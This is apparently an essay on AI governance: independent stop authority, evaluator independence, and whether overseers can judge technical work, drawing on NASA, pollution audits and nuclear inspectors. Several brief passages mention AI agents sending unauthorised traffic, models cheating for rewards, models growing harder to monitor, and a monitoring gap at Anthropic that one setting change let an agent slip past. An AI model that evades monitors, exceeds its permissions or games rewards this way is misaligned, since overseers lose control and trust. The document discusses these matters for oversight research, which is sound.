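In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that every AI company publish who can halt a training run, a release or a running agent, so that a stop would not be left to the executive's willingness to use it. An adequate answer would include the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company that has never stopped anything could answer honestly by saying so, but describing a committee would not be enough.

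They also want people to complete a record before acting on a decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the project going ahead, and only an independent supervisor would see the objector's name. The public summary would name the person who overruled a warning.

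If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would check whether the executive had disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. They would not punish a reasonable decision for having a bad result. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare punishing bad results to judging a surgeon by his death rate, which he can keep low by refusing the sickest patients.

OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a stop, but management made that decision, so it would not show that the advisory group or the board's committee could stop a release that management wanted. Kolter's answer to the Associated Press would also fail the test, because he neither identified a stop nor admitted that there has been none.

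For that situation, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor. An independent team would work inside the company with an employee's access, paid from a fund to which all participating companies contribute. One person on the team, who does not report to the chief executive, would be able to stop three things:

- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
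- the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests them

Other concerns would follow a path much like the one GovAI's researchers propose, but with a time limit at each step and an independent body at the end.

Placing the power to stop near the technical work should help because warnings often appear there first. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, two months before an audit revealed how serious the Hugging Face incident was. But the power to stop would have helped in May only if the person holding it had understood what the traffic meant. The supervisor would need skilled people with time to investigate, as well as the authority to act on what they found.

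Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that their proposal has a practical weakness. A company can publish its arrangements on its own within a week, but an outside supervisor needs a contract, and the company could withdraw from it when facing a stop that might set its work back by years. They therefore expect a law to be necessary eventually. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the records they recommend. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the design with 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that Toyota workers pull to halt a production line, but say these are not evidence that it would work for AI.

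### NASA after Columbia

NASA has tried something similar for two decades. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights that landed safely, so managers had come to treat such strikes as a maintenance problem.

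The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to it as much as the foam had. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, but it could also waive its own technical requirements. Its safety staff depended on it for funding. Engineers who were worried about the wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe.

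The board proposed an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, so that managers could not reclassify foam strikes as routine. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

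NASA first gave this authority to senior engineers under its chief engineer. After 2006 it divided the authority among engineering, safety and health. The people who hold it are funded independently of the projects they check, and their authority comes from NASA's administrator through a separate chain from the project managers'. When a decision leaves a safety risk, the relevant technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must consent to it. The project manager must then formally accept it. Someone who disagrees can take the dispute up both chains to the administrator, who decides.

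The system had a public test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, recommended against launching until NASA redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would put later flights under more schedule pressure. O'Connor and Scolese explained their position publicly. They did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew would have a refuge. The shuttle returned safely.

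The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. But before the launch, everyone knew who had objected, on what grounds, and who had accepted the risk. This is close to the record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. The case also shows that NASA's technical authority can veto the project manager's decisions but not the administrator's.

Later reviewers found that the separation had to be maintained. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, urged the agency in its report for 2014 to manage risk through formal processes with clear accountability. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office found that some officials in the programmes for NASA's new deep-space rocket and capsule held both engineering technical authority and programme duties, and so had to weigh safety against cost and schedule. It noted that the Columbia investigators had identified the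 same conflict, and it recommended that NASA stop combining the two roles. Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic raise a similar concern, although the chief science officer of an AI company has broader duties than a programme engineer.

An AI company would also find parts of NASA's system harder to copy. A shuttle launch happened on a set date, and everyone had to agree beforehand that the shuttle was ready. Training and internal use of an AI model continue for months, so a company must first decide which moments require agreement. The NASA administrator who settled the argument in 2006 answered to the president and Congress, while an AI company's chief executive answers to a board.

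### Who elected the safety officer?

Critics of an expert veto object that stopping a model is partly a value judgment. A safety officer who blocked the hypothetical model described earlier, which raised the risk of an epidemic but brought vaccines sooner, would be making the kind of choice that the Red Book left to officials.

A veto could also make her too cautious. If she allows a release and people die, her name is on the decision. If she blocks it and patients wait another year for a vaccine, few of them will know she was responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that too much personal exposure pushes people toward the decision that is easiest to defend.

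Their main protection is the short, published list. The officer could stop a training run above the agreed size, but not block a model because she disliked its political answers or thought it would destroy jobs. People could argue about the list before anyone knew whose product it would delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add an emergency stop that expires unless the independent body extends it, a fast appeal, and published reasons whenever someone overrides a stop.

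The list narrows the officer's discretion without removing it. Somebody must choose the capability level above which a release can be stopped, and that choice already weighs the benefit of vaccines against the risk of epidemics. Somebody must also decide whether a model has reached that level, and tests of the same danger can support different conclusions, as the two studies of novices in biology did. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules move discretion into defining and measuring the trigger. If the companies wrote the list, they could set the levels so high that no model ever reached them. A legislature would have a better claim to write it, though it would need specialists to explain what the levels meant.

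Taking the veto away from an unelected safety officer leaves the same value judgement with a chief executive who is also unelected and has a larger financial interest in the release. Being unelected is a stronger objection to a veto that binds a regulator or minister, whom voters can at least influence indirectly.

In NASA's version, a specialist's refusal stops the project until a more senior person overrules it and accepts the risk by name. This denies the specialist the final word on how much danger the public should tolerate, and it prevents the executive from going ahead by leaving the specialist out of the meeting, which OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows. In an AI company, the senior person would need to be outside management, on the board's committee or in a public body, because otherwise the chief executive could overrule the refusal and release the model.

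## Can specialists stay independent of the companies they assess?

All four arrangements rely on specialists whose judgement an AI company could influence without bribing anyone. A virologist who hopes for another contract or a statistician who wants a job at the company could settle doubtful points in its favour and sincerely believe that their conclusions were scientifically defensible.

### Four routes to capture

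The table gives an example of each route and the kind of evidence that would expose it.

| Route | How it could affect the virologist | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company pays her laboratory and can hire a different one next time | Her results favour the company more than those of someone who repeats the test for another payer |
| Future jobs and shareholdings | She hopes to work for the company, or owns shares in it | Specialists who later join a company, or who own part of it, judge it more kindly than their colleagues do |
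| Dependence on access | The company lends her unreleased models and could stop | Her drafts soften after the company comments on them, or harsh evaluators get fewer invitations |
| Shared outlook | She trained with the company's researchers and worries about the same dangers | People from other backgrounds draw different conclusions from the same evidence, or ask questions that nobody had tested |

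Some groups refuse payment from AI companies but still depend on them for permission to see unreleased models.

A shared outlook is the hardest to detect, because no contract or payslip records it. It may not even be a fault, since two virologists who agree about a danger may both have read the evidence correctly. But it might take someone with different training to notice anything they had overlooked.

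### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how auditors are paid took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. The medium-sized factories in the experiment each chose and paid a private audit firm. The audit scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

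Factories still looked for lenient auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, switched to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

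1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
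4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures fell just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

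Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm reported more truthfully when its incentives changed, so the old system's false reports were not simply the work of a few dishonest firms.

Credit ratings offer similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

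Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their trial cannot show how much central payment achieved by itself. They suspect that the changes depend on one another. A factory that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe the one it is assigned unless somebody checks the readings, and checks do little if auditors still win business through a reputation for leniency.

The checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI. Two engineers can measure the same wastewater ten days apart and expect similar results, and a second team could rerun an automated test of a model if the company had kept the same version. But nobody can measure whether a company's alignment methods will still work in a year, so there is no known correct answer against which to judge an assessor's accuracy and award a bonus.

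A Gujarat factory that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can turn away one it did not choose. Most proposals for AI envisage a central fund that the audited companies pay into. The trial did not test this, because the researchers raised the money for its fund.

The size of the improvement may therefore not carry over to AI evaluation, especially since evaluators with reputations to protect seem less likely to invent figures than firms selling audits below cost. The failure of the old system is more instructive. Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate that they could lose, but this did not keep them honest while their clients chose and paid them. California's licences for AI auditors could have the same weakness.

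### Examiners who leave for the industry

A bank examiner who hopes to work for a bank might go easy on it. She might also be stricter, because a bank facing strict inspections will pay well for someone who knows how inspectors think.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement in their state was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if leniency earned them jobs. Lucca and colleagues think this is better explained by employers hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules than by employers returning favours. However, they measured total departures and arrivals in each state, so they could not show how any one examiner had treated the bank that later hired her.

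*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that state supervisors rated the same banks more gently than federal supervisors did, and that hopes of a job in banking did not explain the difference. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It concluded that the prospect of private work mostly encouraged tougher enforcement, though it found some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington.

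In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared credit analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts who went to work for a company they had rated inflated that company's ratings before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered.

These findings are compatible, because being tough shows an examiner's skill to every employer in the industry, while doing a favour helps with only one. AI evaluators may be more like the credit analysts, because there are only a few leading developers and an evaluator who gets a job offer from one has quite possibly assessed it. But a developer might prefer to hire the person who found its worst flaw. Probably too few evaluators have moved to developers so far for a similar study in AI, but evaluation groups could make one possible by recording who worked on each assessment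 and where they went next.

### Developers' former staff in government

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, relies heavily on former employees of the companies it tests. Of the five leaders it listed in June 2026, the three who run its technical work had worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind: chief technology officer Jade Leung, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, and research director Chris Summerfield. The other two were the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor.

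Past employment matters less than a continuing financial stake. AISI's list gives the leaders' backgrounds but not their shareholdings. The government has published more about Hogarth, who owned shares in several AI companies when he took the post in June 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, he agreed to the following terms:

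- **Shares.** He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, although the department did not consider that company to be within the institute's scope. He arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.
- **Purchasing.** He takes no part in decisions to buy from companies in which he has a financial interest.
- **Information.** He does not share what he learns in confidence as chair with his outside interests.
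- **Other work.** He remains a partner at the investment firm Plural, but stands aside from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope.

The sale price was fixed at the shares' June 2023 value, whenever the sale took place, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment, including anything his own institute did. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since then, so the term may have cost him a lot of money.

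The agreement cannot remove an investor's general interest in a thriving AI industry. The published summary also includes no limit on what he may invest in after he leaves. But the agreement deals thoroughly with the most obvious conflict, and anyone can read the summary.

Someone on loan from an AI company would find it harder to stay independent, because she would expect to return and her next promotion could depend on managers whose model she had tested. It is unclear whether any developer has lent staff to a public institute. AISI says its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, but does not say whether any are on loan.

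If an institute did borrow a developer's staff, it could adapt the rules of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder that borrows senior people from institutions that may apply for its money. EPSRC requires every secondee to declare interests each year and to keep EPSRC's confidential information out of their other job. Senior secondees may join discussions of broad strategy with no further restriction. They may also advise on plans for a particular field, but they may not take part in formal decisions that could benefit them, their institution or their collaborators. When EPSRC allocates money in their own area, they can do little more than check that the wording of a funding call is clear.

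Under similar rules, an engineer on loan from a developer could discuss the institute's general priorities and advise on how to test models for hacking skills. She could not help decide whose model to test, and would have no influence over a test of her employer's model or a rival's. The rules would be less effective at limiting her influence as an adviser. If she knew that her employer's model was unusually good at one kind of attack, she could steer the plan toward other kinds before anyone made a formal decision. She would also return to her employer knowing how the institute tests models. A confidentiality rule could forbid her to tell her colleagues, but it would be hard to prove that she had ignored that knowledge when preparing the next model.

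### Access that a company can withdraw

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models and needs their cooperation to see anything that is not public.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for strong relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR allowed companies to leave silently. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to readers. METR did keep formal control of the text, sending companies a late draft to inform them rather than to seek their approval.

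The admission is more useful than a general conflict-of-interest statement because it identifies which choices were affected by the evaluator's dependence on the company. Without it, an outsider could have learned this only by comparing drafts. The admission also shows that an evaluator can have editorial control and still use it sparingly.

Evaluators' access also depends on the company employees they deal with, and the company can discipline those employees. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026, and the company and the three disagree about why.

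OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

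Korbak says OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that he tried to follow the company's policies at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

The other two cases have less to do with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says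 she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report that OpenAI's newer models might be harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits while he reasonably thought he was allowed to share it. The policy in force at the time and the messages that supposedly broke it would settle the question. OpenAI could show both to its Safety and Security Committee without publishing them.

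The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. This has not happened, since METR was among the four organisations with which OpenAI announced agreements in November. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a company can make an evaluator's work harder without breaking any agreement between them. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This would take the company little effort and help honest employees, whichever reading of the dispute is correct.

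The researchers' careers also complicate the usual worry about people moving between evaluators and AI companies. Wang led a team at AISI between two periods at OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. If their account is right, people who had worked for evaluators later argued inside the company for outside scrutiny.

### Who funds the evaluators

In November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that evaluation groups are much less independent than they appear. He examined the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. He found that many had grown with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities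 set up evaluation groups, and staff move freely among all of them.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that has also funded METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman accepts that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, do not fit the pattern.

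His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about every conflict would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. He asks readers to imagine that the companies under review were BP and Shell, with a similar network of charities and evaluators around them. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have given their stakes to charity and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that individual motives matter less than the structure, which the public has to be able to trust.

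METR's policies address part of this. Its ban on donations covers employees of frontier companies, and it names many of its funders, who include foundations and the British government. But as METR states it, the ban does not cover people who have only invested in those companies, who are central to Bak-Coleman's complaint. The AI Evaluator Forum says that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, and that payment must not depend on the findings. But it does not rule out payment, and an evaluator whose fee is the same whatever she finds may still want the company to hire her again.

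Bak-Coleman's evidence shows how specialists could be influenced, but not that influence has changed any of their findings. Some recent conduct counts against his argument. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI within weeks of signing an agreement. His comparison with oil companies is also imperfect, because many donors fund these groups out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Such donors may welcome an alarming result even if it lowers the value of their shares.

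His argument about shared outlook is stronger. Evaluators whose funders worry most about AI escaping human control have good reason to study that risk, but they may never examine whether an AI tutor teaches badly. Their reports could be completely honest and still address the wrong risk. A stricter ban on company money would not help with this.

### What each remedy would cost

| Remedy | Route it narrows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
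|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment | Access, future jobs, shared outlook | Someone independent has to run the fund and choose the evaluators |
| Shareholding limits | Shareholdings | Future jobs and a general interest in the industry | Specialists give up large gains, and some will refuse the post |
| Cooling-off periods | Future jobs | Payment, access, shared outlook | Specialists lose income or fall behind |
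| Disclosure | None directly | All four, though readers can allow for them | Little money, but possible false comfort |
| Several evaluators at once | Shared outlook, if their backgrounds differ | Access, if the company picks them all | More money, and more people who know the company's secrets |
| Editorial control | Access, in part | The company's choice of whom to invite back | Some companies may refuse to take part |

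Whether pooled funding keeps evaluators independent depends on who controls the pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing them together and providing the first money. If that industry body also chose the evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to please the industry, though less reason to please any single company. In the Gujarat trial, people with no stake in the factories assigned the auditors. An AI fund should copy that as well as the central payment.

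Shareholding limits would be easiest to apply to public officials and outside evaluators. They would be harder to apply to a company's own safety staff, who often receive part of their pay in shares. If safety staff had to give up their shares while other engineers kept theirs, some of the best researchers would probably choose other work. Hogarth's agreement could be the basis for a milder rule for people who join an institute from a developer. They would keep what their shares were worth on the day they started, but gain nothing from later increases. Somebody would have to buy the shares or hold them on those terms, which is difficult when a company's shares do not trade publicly.

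Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to stop an evaluator from taking one company's secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues want them to protect independence, so theirs would also have to cover the assessed company. An evaluator who could not join a competitor but could immediately join the company she had just assessed would have even more reason to please it.

American banking law has a narrow rule of this kind, which makes certain senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. The study of credit analysts supports keeping the rule narrow, since the analysts favoured only their future employers. A ban on working anywhere in the industry could be counterproductive, because it would remove the incentive to build a reputation for toughness and discourage people from becoming examiners at all. But an AI evaluator who stayed out of the field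 for a year would, at the current pace, miss around six releases from each leading laboratory. An employer or a public fund might have to pay her to do other research in the meantime.

Disclosure is easy, and Brundage and colleagues would make it mandatory for financial relationships, but it works less well than one might expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers disclosed this, they inflated their advice even more, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. Evaluating AI is very different from guessing the value of coins, and professionals have reputations to lose. Still, like those volunteers, an executive who reads that a virologist has a conflict of interest does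 not know how far to adjust her result.

Using several evaluators helps only if they differ in relevant ways, since four groups with the same donors and training might all make the same mistake. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. A further step would be to give two groups the same evidence and have each reach a conclusion before seeing the other's. If the groups had different funders and agreed, their agreement would be less likely to come from a shared outlook.

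Editorial control matters most when a finding is unwelcome. Apollo's contract stops OpenAI from removing a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. METR's experience suggests that evaluators also need enough other work that they can risk losing a company's invitation. Long-term funding from outside the industry would help, as would laws requiring companies to admit evaluators.

### Would strict rules leave enough specialists?

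The simplest protection would be to exclude everyone with ties to the industry. The usual objection is that too few specialists would remain. AISI would have to replace all three people who lead its technical work. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and someone who has never seen a company's monitoring from the inside may not know what to ask about it.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of evaluation than for others. Evaluating alignment methods requires people who have used them, and most of those people work for developers or used to. Virologists' expertise comes from biology, and many virologists at universities and public health agencies have never worked for an AI company. Many statisticians haven't either. A rule that excluded people with industry ties from biological testing would therefore sacrifice much less expertise than one that covered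 all evaluations.

Even when specialists are scarce, an institute can bar its staff from holding shares in the companies they test or negotiating jobs with them, and still keep the knowledge it hired them for. A researcher who leaves OpenAI and sells her shares still knows how OpenAI trains its models. She would also still share some of her former colleagues' assumptions, which is a reason to have people from other fields help choose what to test.

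An institute could also bar former employees from testing their old company's models. At AISI, a former Google DeepMind employee could lead the work on an OpenAI model, and vice versa. This would not work for Irving, who has worked for both companies.

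## Can overseers judge work they could not do themselves?

Even with every conflict of interest removed, the hypothetical head of releases could not check the virologist's report. She might be honest but mistaken, and he would need some way to tell. How hard that is depends partly on how much of her skill she can write down.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that some knowledge could never be put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and the term tacit knowledge comes from his work. One of his examples was cycling. A physicist can state the rule for steering a bicycle so that it stays upright, but nobody learns to ride by studying the rule, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

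Later writers widened the idea. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives a definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps could not. It matters to an overseer whether the knowledge could be put into words. If an engineer has never had time to describe how she sets up a test, her manager can give her a week to do it. But if she could not describe it in a year, the overseer needs access to her or to someone with the same skill.

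### Enough expertise to ask good questions

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Someone with contributory expertise has enough skill and tacit knowledge to take a full part in the work, according to a 2008 book review in American Scientist. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the work competently with the people who do it but could not do it herself. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending some three decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, most of the physicists acting as judges could not tell his written answers from a fellow physicist's.

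Interactional expertise should be enough for most of an overseer's job. The head of releases could ask the virologist why she chose that harmless virus, what result would have changed her mind, and whether another laboratory would have found the same. He would notice if she answered an easier question than the one he had asked. But he could not tell by looking at a dish of cells that they were unhealthy. For that he needs someone else who does such work for a living and has no stake in the virologist's result. The organisation therefore needs both kinds of expertise, even if the person who decides needs only the interactional kind.

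Interactional expertise takes a long time to acquire, however, and a minister may change jobs within two years. The people best able to teach an overseer how to talk about AI testing are also the people he has to judge, so he may pick up their outlook along with their vocabulary. Interactional expertise is also easy to overestimate. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins defines the category so broadly that it puts activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. An executive who has sat through fifty briefings may sound fluent without ever having found a flaw. It would be better evidence of his expertise if specialists sometimes changed their plans because of his questions.

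### What happens when practice stops

An overseer who used to do technical work starts with an advantage, but it fades over time. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a whole field can also lose its know-how. If people stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

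The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers predicted explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One of them had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By the designers' own estimates, the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

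Attempts to copy the atomic bomb also suggest that building one takes know-how that a written design leaves out. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. They also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive, and note that some of the relevant skills survive in neighbouring fields such as civilian nuclear power.

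Skill in testing AI is not at risk of disappearing while so many people work with models every day. But an individual tester's skills may go out of date faster than a weapons designer's, because the physics of a bomb stays the same while AI models keep changing. Someone who last tested a model two years ago knows how to get the best results from models that hardly anyone still uses.

The weapons laboratories also would not use a new program until it had correctly predicted the results of earlier explosions. An executive could likewise ask for a new evaluation's results on older models whose abilities are already well known. If the evaluation ranked them in the wrong order, the executive could see that without understanding how it worked.

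### Where AI evaluation depends on know-how

Suppose testers report that the hypothetical company's model solved 30% of a set of virology problems. The model may be unable to do better, a safeguard may have blocked some of its answers, or the testers may not have got the best out of it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that readers often cannot tell which from published reports. Getting a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes practice with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A specialist who knows similar models might find 30% suspiciously low and keep trying. The head of releases would not know to be suspicious, but he could ask what the testers tried last and whether it raised the score. If it did, they probably stopped too soon.

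A test can also fail in ways that its results do not reveal. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which built the test, required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had broken no rule, since SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report. But an overseer who concluded from the equal scores that o3 was no better at this task would probably have been wrong, and only someone familiar with the test was likely to suspect the error.

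Judging whether a model's advice on biology would work in a laboratory is harder still. Mackenzie and Spinardi observe that some procedures rest on knowledge so specific that even an experienced scientist needs a demonstration or a long period of trial and error. So even a virologist who reads the model's answer may not know whether it would work. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by having people attempt the work, but their trial took eight weeks, and an executive with a release date will often have only the results of a written test.

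Experts are also losing their lead over AI models on written tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, but Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A specialist who would have got a question wrong cannot easily tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible.

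A company's staff have the know-how about its systems. Charnock and colleagues expect interviews to reveal undocumented practices, as well as gaps that staff see in their own safety systems. An evaluator who attends meetings can find out whether decisions about releases and incidents follow the written procedure. Staff can also demonstrate a system step by step, which helps the evaluator design a better test. In one METR interview, an Anthropic employee described strengthening training environments as the company's main defence against models that cheat for rewards. An evaluator who heard this would know where to look first.

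Interviews have their own weaknesses. Employees may hold back for legal reasons or out of loyalty, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they may move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. Staff may also be unaware of a fault. During METR's visit to Anthropic, the evaluator found that monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing one setting let an agent avoid it. To discover this, she needed access to the live system as well as to the staff who ran it.

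### Inspectors who had to keep moving

American nuclear regulators have struggled for decades to give inspectors time to learn a plant without letting them grow too close to its staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978. Congress soon worried that one inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole plant, and might become less objective through daily contact with its staff. The NRC sent specialists from its regional offices to supplement the inspectors' knowledge. Its measures to protect their objectivity included limiting each posting to three years, which it extended to five in 1981.

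GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) questioned the limit on how long the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors could stay at one plant. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that residents needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. It agreed that moving gave inspectors useful variety of experience, but feared that many would resign rather than move. The NRC estimated that a move cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. It had concluded that residents had generally not lost their objectivity, though it had few ways to measure this. The GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them, and the NRC agreed.

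An inspector who takes one to two years to become fully proficient spends 20% to 40% of a five-year posting below full proficiency. The table gives this share, the learning time divided by the length of the posting, for each version of the policy, assuming that the inspector stays for the maximum time allowed. The dates come from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's top manager.

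| From | Limit on a posting | Share spent below full proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | 33% to 67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | 20% to 40% |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Depends on the inspector |
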